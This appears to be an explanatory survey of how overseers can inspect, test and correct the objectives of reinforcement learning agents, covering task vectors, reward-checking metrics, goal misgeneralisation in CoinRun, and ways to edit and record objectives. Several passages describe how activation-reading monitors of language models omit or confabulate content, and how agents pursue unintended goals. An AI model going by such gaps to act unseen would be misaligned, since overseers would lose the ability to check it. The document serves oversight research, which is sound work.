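Another approach is to give the overseer something readable just before the agent calculates the vector. *RLZero* (Sikchi, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) turns an instruction such as "do lunges" into behaviour. First, a video model generates frames of what the task might look like. For each frame, the system finds the most similar image in the agent's recorded experience. It then averages the features of the matching states to get the task vector, as it would for a demonstration.

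A person can look at both the imagined frames and the matching images. Sikchi and colleagues report that a failure in either step remains interpretable. The small video model produced poor frames for "kick" and for "raise hand while standing in place". In other cases, the search matched the background of an image instead of the body. It also confused the head of a simple walking figure with its legs, because the two look almost the same. An overseer who saw an upside-down walker among the matching images would know before running the agent that something had gone wrong.

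RLZero took about 25 seconds per instruction. On 25 tasks with simulated bodies, GPT-4o compared videos of RLZero and a baseline agent, and preferred RLZero in 83.2% of cases. The best alternative, which trained for three to five hours on each task, was preferred in 76.8% of its own comparisons.

Sikchi and colleagues also tried skipping the frames, using a small network to map the instruction directly to the vector. On the walking figure, the win rate fell from 91.4% to 65.7%. The readable frames therefore improved performance in this test, although a better-trained network might close the gap. The comparison covers only seven tasks with five runs each.

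The frames show how the system has interpreted the instruction, but they are not a translation of the vector. Averaging discards their order, so a video of someone standing up and the same video in reverse would give nearly the same z, although the system preserves some of the difference by using a few preceding frames to match velocities. An overseer could check for lost information by decoding the vector and comparing its highest-scoring states with the frames. Sikchi and colleagues didn't test whether people who see the frames can predict the agent's mistakes.

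### Task vectors in language models

In language model research, "task vector" has a related meaning. If a prompt contains a few examples, such as "hot, cold" and "tall, short", a model can continue the pattern with new words. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) explains that researchers can extract a vector from the model's *activations*, the numbers inside its network, and insert it while the model processes another prompt. The model may then do the same task without seeing any examples. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) also builds such vectors from written instructions.

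*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a weighted sum of the examples in the prompt, which would make it similar to the average that a robot computes from a demonstration. But according to the paper, how these vectors encode a task is poorly understood. The formula for the implied reward can't decode them, because they don't come from a reward and there is no counterpart of B.

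Researchers have trained language models to describe activations in words. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains a model to answer questions about vectors from inside another model, including the difference between two vectors. An overseer could ask such an oracle what task a vector represents. However, *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) finds that fine-tuned oracles can omit concepts that are present in the activations. A reassuring answer might therefore reflect a gap in the oracle's training.

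A *natural language autoencoder* describes a vector in English without being asked questions about it. One model writes the description, and another tries to reconstruct the vector from the description alone. Training rewards the first model for descriptions that make the reconstruction accurate. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) reports that the reconstructions capture about 0.6 to 0.8 of the variation in the activations of three Claude models. It adds that this score compares vectors and doesn't measure whether the descriptions are true.

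The four-room example has the same problem. An overseer could decode the kitchen vector as "0.5 in the kitchen and −0.5 in the lab", encode that description and get exactly the same vector. "Stay out of the lab" would also pass this test, even if the designer had only mentioned the kitchen.

*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports that the autoencoders' descriptions contain verifiably false claims about the text a model is reading, at a rate that doesn't fall with training. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Chen (2026) found that descriptions became more useful for predicting a model's behaviour as training continued, but also contained more unsupported details. When Chen instead trained the describer to convey the whole range of activations that would fit a description, the gain in usefulness remained and unsupported details increased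 more slowly.

A better check uses cases where the answer is known. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) does this with English essays by people with nine native languages. A model may detect the writer's native language but decline to state it, and the test measures whether the description of the model's activations includes it. A comparable test for a robot would be to encode many reward functions, give people only the decoded versions, and count how often they correctly predicted what the robot did.

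Comparing two translators can also expose mistakes. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gave the same activations to an activation oracle and an autoencoder, and their answers shared only a minority of concepts.

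## Can an overseer check an objective by testing behaviour?

An overseer can read a reward function, correctly find nothing wrong with it, and still end up with an agent that pursues something else. The difference may not appear until the agent meets conditions that were missing from its training. So the overseer also has to test the agent, and should choose tests that include such conditions.

### The coin at the end of the level

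The standard example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent with a reward of 10 for the coin and 0 for everything else. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still avoiding the enemies.

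This reward has no fault for a reader to find. But in the training levels, an agent that always headed right earned as much as one that pursued the coin, and heading right was apparently easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*. The agent keeps its abilities in a new environment but earns little of the intended reward, because it acts as if it had a different reward. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that the formal definition doesn't specify how little reward counts as "low".

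In another of their games, the agent earned a reward only for opening chests, and each chest needed a key. Keys were scarce during training. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests. Like the agents in Hungry-Thirsty, it treated a means as an end, even though its reward code, unlike theirs, didn't reward the means.

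An overseer who tests for a goal needs to know how often an agent without that goal would reach it by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a baseline agent that took no account of the coin still got it in 55.5% of test levels, because the coin was often in its way. An agent with the standard training got it in 59%, which without the baseline might suggest that it wanted the coin but was clumsy.

A zero-shot agent with the same experience would have this ambiguity in its task vector. If the coin is at the right-hand end in every stored state, code that rewards reaching the coin and code that rewards reaching the end give the same reward for each state, so they produce the same task vector z. If the coin is then placed elsewhere, the agent's behaviour depends on how its networks generalise to levels unlike any in the data.

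### How many tests are enough?

In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents learned to find coins anywhere after training with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level. In a maze, however, an agent trained to find cheese near the top right corner kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese had appeared across quite a large area during training.

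*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why an agent may still learn the wrong goal when that goal conflicts with the intended one in a few training levels. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1, and training stops once the agent's average return is within 0.01 of the best possible. If the two goals conflict in no more than 1% of levels, an agent that pursues the wrong goal everywhere loses at most 0.01 on average, so training can stop without correcting it.

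The same arithmetic applies to an overseer who tests the agent on random levels. If the two goals conflict in one level out of 1,000, a hundred random tests have only about a 10% chance of including such a level. Raising the chance to 95% would take about 3,000 tests.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training against an adversary that looks for levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return. They prove that if this training comes within ε of its ideal result, the agent will lose no more than ε on any mixture of the levels the adversary can choose. In their experiments, current versions of the method were more robust than ordinary training, though some agents still learned the wrong goal. An overseer could use the same kind of search to choose tests. But the search needs a reward that is reliable in the unusual levels, and it can't find a conflict that arises only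 outside the simulator.

More recent work suggests that agents' unintended goals are at least predictable. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular shape and colour in a maze, then trained most of them on a second object. They tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 runs per pair. The agents had never had to choose between two rewarded objects in training. Even so, when Brown and Young gave each object a single score per agent, the scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 90% of held-out pairs. A moderate number of tests can therefore reveal a good deal about how an agent will choose in other tests.

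An agent's preferences are harder to guess without testing. In these mazes, shape usually mattered more than colour. Yet when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89% of the time. Brown and Young found that preferences from the first stage of training persisted after the second, and that reversing the order of the stages could change the result considerably. An overseer who read only the latest reward function would miss the effects of earlier training.

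### Watching the agent or explaining its reward

An overseer who wants to know which parts of a trained agent's reward matter most to it could watch videos of the agent or look at an explanation of the rewards it expects. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) compared the two.

Their explanation, *reward decomposition*, requires an agent that learns a separate action value for each term of its reward. For a car, a bar chart might show how much future reward the agent expects after a given action from each of three terms: speeding up, changing lanes and keeping right. Some participants saw these charts beside still images, while others saw short videos. The images and videos showed either randomly chosen moments or moments when the choice of action made a big difference.

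For each pair of terms, participants said which one the agent prioritised, or that it was indifferent. After screening, 127 people judged four driving agents and 159 judged three agents playing Pacman. The bars significantly improved accuracy in both games. Selecting important moments for the videos helped only in Pacman. The table shows the average success rate in two difficult cases, where the agent's preference was slight.

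| What participants saw | Driver that preferred speed to changing lanes | Pacman that preferred ghosts to pills |
|---|---|---|
| Videos, random moments | 18% | 12% |
| Videos, important moments | 26% | 30% |
| Images with bars, random moments | 44% | 20% |
| Images with bars, important moments | 55% | 31% |

Guessing among three answers would be right about 33% of the time, so none of the methods helped enough in the Pacman case. Participants did better with the bars than with the important-moment videos, but they were no more confident or satisfied.

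Pacman shows why expected totals can be more informative than the reward code. The basic reward was 1 for a normal pill, 5 for a power pill and between 20 and 160 for a ghost. The agent concentrated on normal pills because the maze contains so many of them, although many readers would expect an agent with this reward to hunt ghosts.

The evidence for reward bars is mixed. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, an experiment with 124 people and a simple strategy game, bars significantly improved understanding only when combined with saliency maps. Bars can also misrepresent why an agent acts. Septon and colleagues' agents chose actions directly from the values in the chart, but many agents use one network to predict reward and another to act. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that these two networks had learned different wrong goals, so a chart of the predicted rewards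 would not have explained the agent's actions.

A forward-backward agent could provide such bars without extra training. Its reward encoding is additive, so each term of the code has its own vector, z_c, and F(s, a, z)·z_c estimates how much reward the agent will collect from that term. A term that B can't represent, like the equal penalties on the kitchen and the lab in the four-room building, would have a bar of zero in every state, so an overseer would see immediately that the encoding had dropped it.

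Videos show what the agent really does, but viewers can misjudge it, as the weak match between ratings and benchmark scores in parts of BIRD suggests. Lindsay Sanneman and Julie Shah compared a wider range of explanations in *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022). As the number of features grew, people understood rewards less well and found the work harder. Giving them the reward directly was effective however many features there were, though full or nearly full information also increased their workload.

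The next best method was to group related features. For a humanoid, this might mean presenting the penalties for slipping feet, rolling ankles and overextended joints as one feature called "moves safely". Grouping also reduced people's workload when rewards were complex. But an overseer who saw only "moves safely" couldn't tell that none of the penalties concerned bystanders.

*An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Sanneman, Tucker and Shah, 2023) used software to create the groupings, with a setting that trades detail for simplicity. More detailed explanations took more work to use, and people understood the reward's features less well when the explanations lost more information about the reward. In one of two test domains, however, the amount of lost information didn't predict how well people understood the agent's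 behaviour.

Knowing an agent's reward weights and knowing its behaviour seem to be separate kinds of understanding. In *Transparent Value Alignment*, Sanneman (2023) analysed several measures of agreement between people's rewards and agents' rewards and found two underlying components: how similar the features and weights were, and how similar the resulting policies were. An overseer who can recite the weights may therefore still need to be tested on whether they can predict what the agent will do.

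### Scoring a reward against people's judgments

Training an agent to test every draft of a reward is slow. The *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*, which Muslimani and colleagues introduced in 2025, tests the reward on recorded runs instead. A person compares pairs of runs and says which is better. A program then works out the return of each run and checks whether the returns put each pair in the same order:

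coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X) × (P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs on which the person and the reward agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number that only the person considers equal. The result is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

The reward code for walking with the left hand up doesn't specify a direction. Suppose the overseer wants the robot to walk forward. Each run lasts ten seconds, or 300 steps, and we can ignore discounting.

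| Run the overseer prefers | Other run | Returns | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward, left hand up | Forward, hands down | 300 and 0 | Agree |
| Forward, left hand up | Standing, left hand up | 300 and 0 | Agree |
| Forward, left hand up half the time | Standing, left hand up | 150 and 0 | Agree |
| Forward, left hand up | Backward, left hand up | 300 and 300 | Tied under the reward |
| Forward, left hand up half the time | Backward, left hand up | 150 and 300 | Disagree |

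So P is 3, Q is 1, X is 1 and Y is 0, and the coefficient is 2 / √(5 × 4), or 0.45. The overseer can find the fault from the last two rows. If the overseer adds a condition that the robot must move forward, the backward run earns 0, all five pairs agree and the coefficient rises to 1.

Even then, the reward could be wrong in ways that these runs don't test. The robot would still earn the full reward with both hands up, but none of the runs shows this. If the robot happened to head for the same wall in every forward run, a condition that rewarded it for approaching that wall would also score 1.

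The coefficient spares the overseer some false alarms. Muslimani and colleagues prove that it doesn't change when a reward is scaled up, or when the reward is shaped in the way that leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The shaping result requires both runs in each pair to start from the same state and, strictly, never end.

A fairly high coefficient can hide a serious disagreement because every pair counts equally. In their driving example (10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash), a car that crashes on one trip in ten averages 4, so the reward ranks it above a parked car. Most people would rank those two the other way round, but their ranking would match the reward's on the other five pairs among these four options, so the coefficient would be 0.67.

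### Two small studies of the coefficient

In the 2025 study, this coefficient helped 11 practitioners choose between Hungry-Thirsty rewards, raising their success rate from 65% to 93%. Muslimani and colleagues report this rise of 28 percentage points as a 41% relative increase. Participants also found the task less demanding with it.

The test favoured the coefficient, though. The "domain expert" ranking of the 12 runs came from the task's own measure of success, the number of steps without hunger, which the study also used to decide which reward was better. A human expert would probably be less consistent and might care about other things.

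Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) set a harder task in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*. Another 11 practitioners adjusted eight weights in a reward for Lunar Lander. This time a person, one of the researchers, had compared the runs. Six participants saw the coefficient after every change. The other five saw only the returns of the two runs in each pair, though they could in principle have counted the agreements from these.

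Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts for the group with the coefficient and 20% for the group without it. The difference was statistically significant, but the groups were tiny. The group without the coefficient had five participants, and its standard error was also 20 percentage points. Allowing for rounding, this is only possible if one participant's reward worked almost every time and the other four almost never. If one more participant's reward had worked as well, the group's average would have doubled.

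The task was still hard with the coefficient. Participants who had it changed their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 times without it. Every landing succeeded with the game's standard reward, so even the better group fell well short of what was possible.

Repeatedly changing a reward and retesting it on the same pairs also weakens the test. A reward that ordered five pairs at random would have a 1 in 32 chance of getting them all right. Someone who tried 40 such rewards on the same five pairs would have about a 72% chance of seeing at least one perfect score. An overseer should therefore keep some comparisons back for a final test.

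More comparisons help, but they take time. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) used the coefficient to filter reward code that a language model had written for a racing game. It took about 100 comparisons for the coefficient to predict comfortably better than chance which rewards would produce the preferred drivers. In Hungry-Thirsty, coefficients from 12 runs closely matched those from 1,200. A full ranking of 12 runs contains 66 comparisons, so the difference between the two results is smaller than it looks.

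People also disagree with each other. In the racing study, two people who knew the game agreed on 78.5% of pairs. If there are no ties, a reward that perfectly matched one person's judgments would score only about 0.57 against the other's, so a coefficient well below 1 doesn't necessarily mean that the reward is faulty.

### Applying the coefficient to a task vector

The calculation uses only the return of each run, so it works whether or not the reward is readable. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) applies it to learned rewards, comparing them with the reward built into each task. For a humanoid that had to stand up, the coefficients for five methods ranged from −0.01 to 0.63. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses the calculation similarly.

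An overseer could also score each run by adding up the implied reward of a task vector. In the four-room building, suppose someone prefers a run that stays in the kitchen to one that stays in the hall and to one that stays in the lab, but has no preference between two equally long routes to the kitchen, one through the hall and one through the lab. Code that gives a reward of 1 in the kitchen matches all three judgements, so its coefficient is 1. If that code is converted to a task vector, the vector's implied reward penalises the lab, which breaks the tie between the routes. The two preferences still match, so P is 2, and the broken tie makes Y 1. The coefficient drops to 2 / √(2 × 3), or 0.82, and the size of the drop measures what was lost in the conversion.

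There seems to be no published case of this. Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) come closest in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*. They score each short run by its average implied reward, which they get by averaging B over the run and comparing the result with z. They then search for the vector whose scores best fit a set of preferences between runs. An overseer could use the same scoring method to audit an existing vector.

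### Verifying a robot with a few questions

If an overseer knows enough about the form of a robot's reward, a few questions may be enough to check it. Daniel Brown and colleagues studied such tests in 2021 and called them *value alignment verification*.

Suppose a delivery robot loses 1 point for each step and b points for each puddle it goes through, and its owner thinks b should be 5. In the owner's building, avoiding a puddle always takes either at most 3 extra steps or at least 8. The owner wants the robot to make the short detours but not the long ones, which it will do if b is between 3 and 8. The owner can verify this with just two questions, asking whether the robot would take 3 extra steps to avoid a puddle and whether it would take 8. A robot that would take 3 extra steps would also take 2, so the owner needn't ask about other detours.

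With more features, each choice the owner cares about puts a similar limit on the weights. Many of these limits follow from others, so the test only has to cover those that don't.

The saving depends on strong assumptions. The robot's reward must be a weighted sum of features that the tester knows, the robot must act optimally under that reward, and the owner must know their own weights. If the robot has instead learned a collection of habits, the tester can't be sure from its answer about a 3-step detour what it would do about a 2-step one. For robots that can only show what they would do in a given state, Brown and colleagues had to use rules of thumb to choose the questions.

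A robot with b equal to 7 would pass this test and behave perfectly in the owner's building. In a building where the detours are 6 steps long, it would walk round puddles the owner would want it to go through. The test also has only two outcomes, pass and fail. Muslimani and colleagues argue that this makes it less useful for improving a reward, since a nearly right reward gets the same result as a terrible one.

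### Measuring the distance between two rewards

If the overseer already has a reward they trust, they can compare a new one with it directly. *EPIC*, which Adam Gleave and colleagues introduced in 2021, does this without training an agent. It first puts both rewards into a standard form that removes any shaping. It then calculates the correlation, ρ, between them over a sample of possible steps, and converts it to a distance:

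distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

A distance of 0 means that the two rewards are equivalent on the sample, and 1 means that they are exact opposites. If both rewards depend only on the current state, as in the four-room building, the correlation between their scores for each room determines the distance. Code that gives 1 in the kitchen has a correlation of 0.82 with the reward implied by its task vector, so the distance between them is 0.30. Code that gives −1 in the lab produces the same vector and is also 0.30 from the implied reward.

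Muslimani and colleagues object that a trusted reward is often unavailable, and that anyone who had one would rarely need another. The method is still a sensible way to compare a revised reward with the previous version, or a task vector with the code it came from.

The result also depends on the sample. If the sample comes from the town where every school has a speed camera, a reward for slowing down near schools and one for slowing down near cameras have a distance of 0. Rare events barely affect the distance, even serious ones. Suppose a car's reward is 10 on arrival, −50 for a crash and 0 otherwise, and that 1% of the sampled states are arrivals and one in 100,000 is a crash. A reward that gave +50 for a crash would be only 0.16 away, about half the distance between the kitchen code and its own task vector. An overseer can include more crashes in the sample, but only if they already suspect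 that the two rewards differ on crashes.

Like the coefficient, EPIC tests the reward, not what an agent has learned from it. CoinRun's reward was exactly the intended one, so its EPIC distance from the intended reward is 0, but the agent still ran past the coin.

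## How can an objective be corrected in each form?

An overseer who finds a fault in an objective has to fix the fault without introducing another. With a zero-shot agent, the overseer can try corrections without retraining, but may not notice a bad one until the robot moves.

### Changing a term in the code

An overseer can correct reward code by changing a number, adding a penalty or deleting a term. A file comparison will show exactly what changed, but the effect on the agent's behaviour is harder to predict. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, describe how engineers revise a reward repeatedly because a change that corrects a robot's behaviour in one environment breaks it in another.

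A forward-backward agent's encoding is linear, so adding a term to the code adds that term's vector to z. Li and colleagues used this to make the real robot walk backwards with its arms raised, and they also combined arm-raising with walking sideways at 0.7 metres per second. Eight of their 24 test rewards in simulation similarly combined arm positions with walking or turning.

An overseer who wants two behaviors at once, however, has to write a new reward with the combined condition and encode that, because a sum of two rewards doesn't require both. The code for walking with the left hand up, for example, gives a reward only if both conditions hold. If an engineer instead adds a walking reward to a hand-raising reward, the robot earns half the maximum for doing either one alone, and it may do only one if doing both makes it likely to fall.

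Rescaling can weaken the original task even though its line in the code hasn't changed. If the new term's vector is as long as the old one and at right angles to it, their sum is 1.41 times as long, so rescaling it to the usual length shrinks each part to about 71%. The original task then counts for less against BFM-Zero's safety penalties, whose weights stay the same.

### Editing the kitchen reward

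The four-room building shows how an edit can go wrong. The overseer starts with code that gives a reward of 1 in the kitchen, then adds one penalty. The table lists the new vector and the reward it implies in each room, before rescaling.

| Added penalty | z | Kitchen | Hall | Study | Lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.25, 0.25) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 1 in the lab | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
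| 0.5 in the hall | (0.125, 0.375) | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| 1 in the hall | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 in the hall | (−0.25, 0.75) | 0.5 | −1 | 1 | −0.5 |

The lab penalty doubles the length of the vector without changing its direction, so an agent that rescales z will behave exactly as before.

The original vector already implied a penalty in the lab, but the overseer can't make that penalty any larger relative to the kitchen reward. After rescaling, each step in the kitchen is worth 2 and each step in the lab −2, whether the penalty in the code is 1 or 100. Suppose a short cut takes the agent through the lab for one step and gets it to the kitchen five steps sooner. Ignoring discounting, the agent gains 10 and loses 2, so it takes the short cut, even when the penalty in the code is 100 and the overseer would expect it to go round.

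The hall penalty changes the agent's behaviour, but the hall and the study have opposite B vectors, so anything that lowers the hall's score raises the study's by the same amount. With a penalty of 1, the study is as attractive as the kitchen, and an agent that starts in the study gains nothing by leaving. If the overseer thinks the penalty is too weak and doubles it, the study becomes twice as attractive as the kitchen.

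A penalty of 0.5 would be a workable compromise because the kitchen would still score highest, but the overseer would have to decode the vector after each edit to find that value. BFM-Zero's vectors have 256 numbers instead of two, which leaves much more room to separate situations, but the same problem can arise wherever B gives two situations nearly opposite vectors.

### Treating written rewards as evidence

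Even a good edit covers only the situations the overseer thought about. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot treat a written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, not as the definition of it. In the paper's example, Alice writes a reward for a robot that will cross grass and dirt to reach a target. She doesn't mention lava, because there was none where she tested the robot.

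They assume that designers tend to write rewards that work well in the environments they have in mind:

probability of writing a reward ∝ exp(β × true return of the behaviour it produces there)

The true return is the return measured by the designer's real standard, and β is how good the robot assumes the designer is at designing rewards. The robot infers from the written reward which real rewards Alice might have had in mind. Rewards that differ only in how they score lava would all have produced the same behaviour in her tests, so the robot can't rule any of them out from her code.

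Suppose the robot allows for three possible lava scores, −5, 0 and 5, and each extra step subtracts 0.1. A short route crosses one square of lava, and a longer route avoids it by taking four more steps. If the robot plans for the worst case, it takes the longer route, because losing 0.4 is better than losing 5. If it took Alice's code literally, it would score lava as 0 and take the short route.

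Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested their cautious agents on simulated maps that were 5% lava, a terrain absent from the training maps. These agents entered lava less often than agents that followed the written reward literally. The task was harder when a classifier had first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that the same caution would make the robot avoid a giant pot of gold if Alice had never mentioned gold. Their method requires the real reward to be, at least roughly, a weighted sum of known features, and it uses a simple model of designers' mistakes. The caution also makes the robot's behaviour harder to predict from the code. To predict the detour round the lava, an overseer would need to know which maps Alice had tested and which alternative rewards the robot was considering.

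Ratner and colleagues use the same idea to make correction easier. The designer writes a separate reward for each environment, and the software infers a common reward that would explain them all. The designer can therefore fix the reward for one environment without directly undoing the work on another.

"Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer" compared writing a separate reward for each environment with writing a single reward for all of them, in a grid world and in a robot-arm task. People writing separate rewards took 51.4% less time on average, and the results had 69.8% less regret (return lost relative to optimal behavior) in new environments. The advantage was greatest when each environment contained only some of the relevant features. In the grid world, participants saw the correct path and had to find a reward that produced it, so the study didn't test whether they could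 work out what they wanted. The method also combines the separate rewards into one that no one wrote, although an overseer can still read its weights.

The overseer must still find the environments where the reward fails. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021), the robot proposes them. After each draft of the reward, the robot looks for an environment in which the designer's next revision would reveal the most about the real reward. The designer then fixes the reward for that environment, and the process repeats.

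In their study, 14 robotics experts designed rewards for a simulated car that had to change lanes among other vehicles and obstacles. The researchers compared environments proposed by the robot with random ones and with crowded ones that looked difficult. The robot's environments led to rewards with the fewest violations, such as collisions or leaving the road, on average. Some of the most useful environments looked easy. On one road with only two other vehicles, the draft reward made the car crash. Other environments exposed near misses that broke none of the researchers' seven rules.

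The search needs a simulator and a realistic range of environments, and He and Dragan warn that it can't protect against conditions outside that range. If the designer adds a new feature later, the software has to reinterpret all the earlier rewards with that feature included.

### Changing or masking a goal

An overseer usually corrects a goal state by replacing it. They can add "the vase is intact" to a list of facts and have a planner look for a new plan. They can also give BFM-Zero a different pose, which a small network encodes in one pass. In both cases the intended end state is easy to foresee, but the agent's route to it is no easier to predict than before.

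A goal state can specify too much. For example, a pose meant to show a raised left hand also fixes the position of the right knee. *Masking* a goal means marking the parts that the agent should ignore. B needs a complete description of the body, so it can't take a masked goal, but the overseer can get a similar effect by averaging B over many stored states in which the left hand is up and everything else varies. The resulting vector points in the same direction as the one computed from code that rewards any state with the left hand up.

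Masking can also erase a goal. In the four-room building, "the kitchen or the lab" becomes (0, 0), because those two rooms' vectors cancel.

Some corrections require a new encoder. As *Latent Jacobian Steer* (2026) points out, BFM-Zero's encoder B receives no information about objects, so no edit to the reward code or the goal pose can add "don't hit the door" to z. An overseer can write such a term for *I-BFM* only because its developers trained F and B with objects from the start.

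### Adding demonstrations

Recordings are often hard to edit, so an overseer usually corrects a demonstration by making another. If the agent averages its recordings, one good example has little effect. After ten equally long recordings with the arm too low, an eleventh with the arm at the right height moves the average only one eleventh of the way to that height. Deleting the bad recordings would work better. An agent that learned by behavioural cloning would need further training, and its response to the correction is harder to predict.

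It also matters whether the person knows what the new demonstration has to correct. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) studies a robot that carries a coffee mug past a laptop. If a person's demonstrations pass the laptop at many different distances, the robot can't tell whether the distance is unimportant or the person was concentrating on keeping the mug upright.

In one model of demonstrations, the person's behaviour depends on how much a feature matters to them multiplied by how much attention they paid to it, so a feature with importance 5 and attention 0.1 produces the same demonstrations as one with importance 0.5 and attention 1. The robot looks for features that vary more across the demonstrations than they would if the person had been controlling them, then asks the person about those features by name.

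The researchers tested the wording of the request with 12 people, who guided a real robot arm by hand. They told everyone the four aims: keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, and keep away from electronics and people. Each participant worked under three conditions. In one, the robot only asked for demonstrations. In another, it first showed how it would do the task. In the third, it named the feature it was uncertain about, such as distance to the laptop.

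The software then learned a new reward from the old and new demonstrations together. The table shows how much better or worse the movements chosen with the new reward were, as a fraction of the range of true rewards among the test movements.

| Request | How the software used the demonstrations | Change |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | All alike | −0.018 |
| Robot showed its current behaviour | All alike | −0.016 |
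| Robot named the feature | More weight on the named feature in new demonstrations | +0.021 |
| Robot named the feature | All alike | −0.017 |

Naming the feature led to a small improvement, and only when the software took the request into account. When Merker and colleagues applied the special weighting to all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant. But there would be no good reason to assume that people had concentrated on a feature that hadn't been named.

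The request made people less careful about features that the robot hadn't named. When the robot asked about distance to the person, for example, distance to the laptop varied 3.36 times as much between participants as it did without guidance. Software that treated all the demonstrations alike could infer that people didn't care about the laptop, so correcting one part of the objective could make another part wrong.

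Participants who watched the robot's current behaviour often misidentified the feature at fault, so watching was a poor substitute for being told which feature it was. Even so, five participants preferred watching, five preferred being told the feature and two preferred no guidance. There was no significant difference in workload.

People can still interpret a named feature differently. When the robot said it was uncertain about distance to the laptop, some people demonstrated a safe working distance and ended up closer than before, while others kept as far away as they could. Merker and colleagues suggest adding a picture of the intended behaviour. The robot always named the right feature in this study, so the results don't show what happens when it asks about the wrong one.

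### Moving the vector itself

An overseer can search for a better task vector, z, without changing the reward code, goal pose or demonstration. The search tries many vectors and keeps those that produce the best behaviour, without retraining the policy.

Li and colleagues attached a 4-kilogram weight to the real robot's torso and gave the robot the vector for a pose on one leg. The robot lost its balance and hit something within 5 seconds. They then used the *cross-entropy method* to search for a better vector in the simulator, starting from the original. This method tests a batch of random variations, keeps the best few and generates the next batch around them. The score included a point for each moment when the right foot was more than 15 centimetres up and there was no unwanted contact. With the resulting vector, the robot stood on one leg for over 15 seconds.

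Adjusting a whole sequence of vectors for a leap on a floor with different friction reduced the tracking error by about 29%. Such searches can be large. Each search for better vectors for versions of the model with longer or shorter z ran for 20 rounds of 1,024 candidates, or about 20,000 in total.

The improvement makes the objective harder to audit. Before the search, the overseer could identify z as the encoding of a pose in a picture. The new vector doesn't encode that pose. It doesn't encode the scoring rule either, because the search used the rule only to compare runs. Decoding the vector would give an implied reward that nobody wrote. The vector may also work only while the robot carries the weight, and the overseer couldn't tell this from the 256 numbers.

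One safeguard is to limit how far the search can move from the original vector. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* subtracts a penalty that grows with the squared distance between the new vector and the original. *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) measures the *cosine similarity* between the two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

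A high similarity to the original vector is only partly reassuring. In the four-room building, the vector with the 0.5 penalty in the hall has a similarity of 0.89, yet it makes the study half as attractive as the kitchen. An overseer would do better to decode both vectors and look at the states whose scores changed most.

Some searches for a task vector, z, have no readable objective to return to. *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) finds z through trial and error, using a reward whose rule the agent can't inspect. *Latent Jacobian Steer* gets BFM-Zero to do tasks with objects, such as opening a door, by calculating how small changes in z alter the robot's actions and testing the physical effects in a simulator. Decoding these vectors could only describe body movements, so the overseer would have to look at the search settings to learn what the robot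 was supposed to do to the door.

### Recording where an objective came from

Someone who inherits a task vector can check its origin only if they can calculate it again. For BFM-Zero, this would require the following:

| What to save | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The code, pose or recording, with any files that the code imports | This is the only form that people can readily compare with what they wanted |
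| The sampled states | Li and colleagues use 400,000, and another sample gives a different vector |
| The random seed | It reproduces the sample, but only if the stored data hasn't changed |
| The version of B | Retraining can change the meaning of every entry in z |
| The version of the policy | The same z can produce different behaviour after further training |
| Details of any search | The result depends on the starting vector, score, seed and simulator settings, including any extra weight |
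| The final vector | A repeated search may not give exactly the same result |

None of this is expensive to store. The vector takes up about a kilobyte, and the sampled states would take less than a gigabyte.

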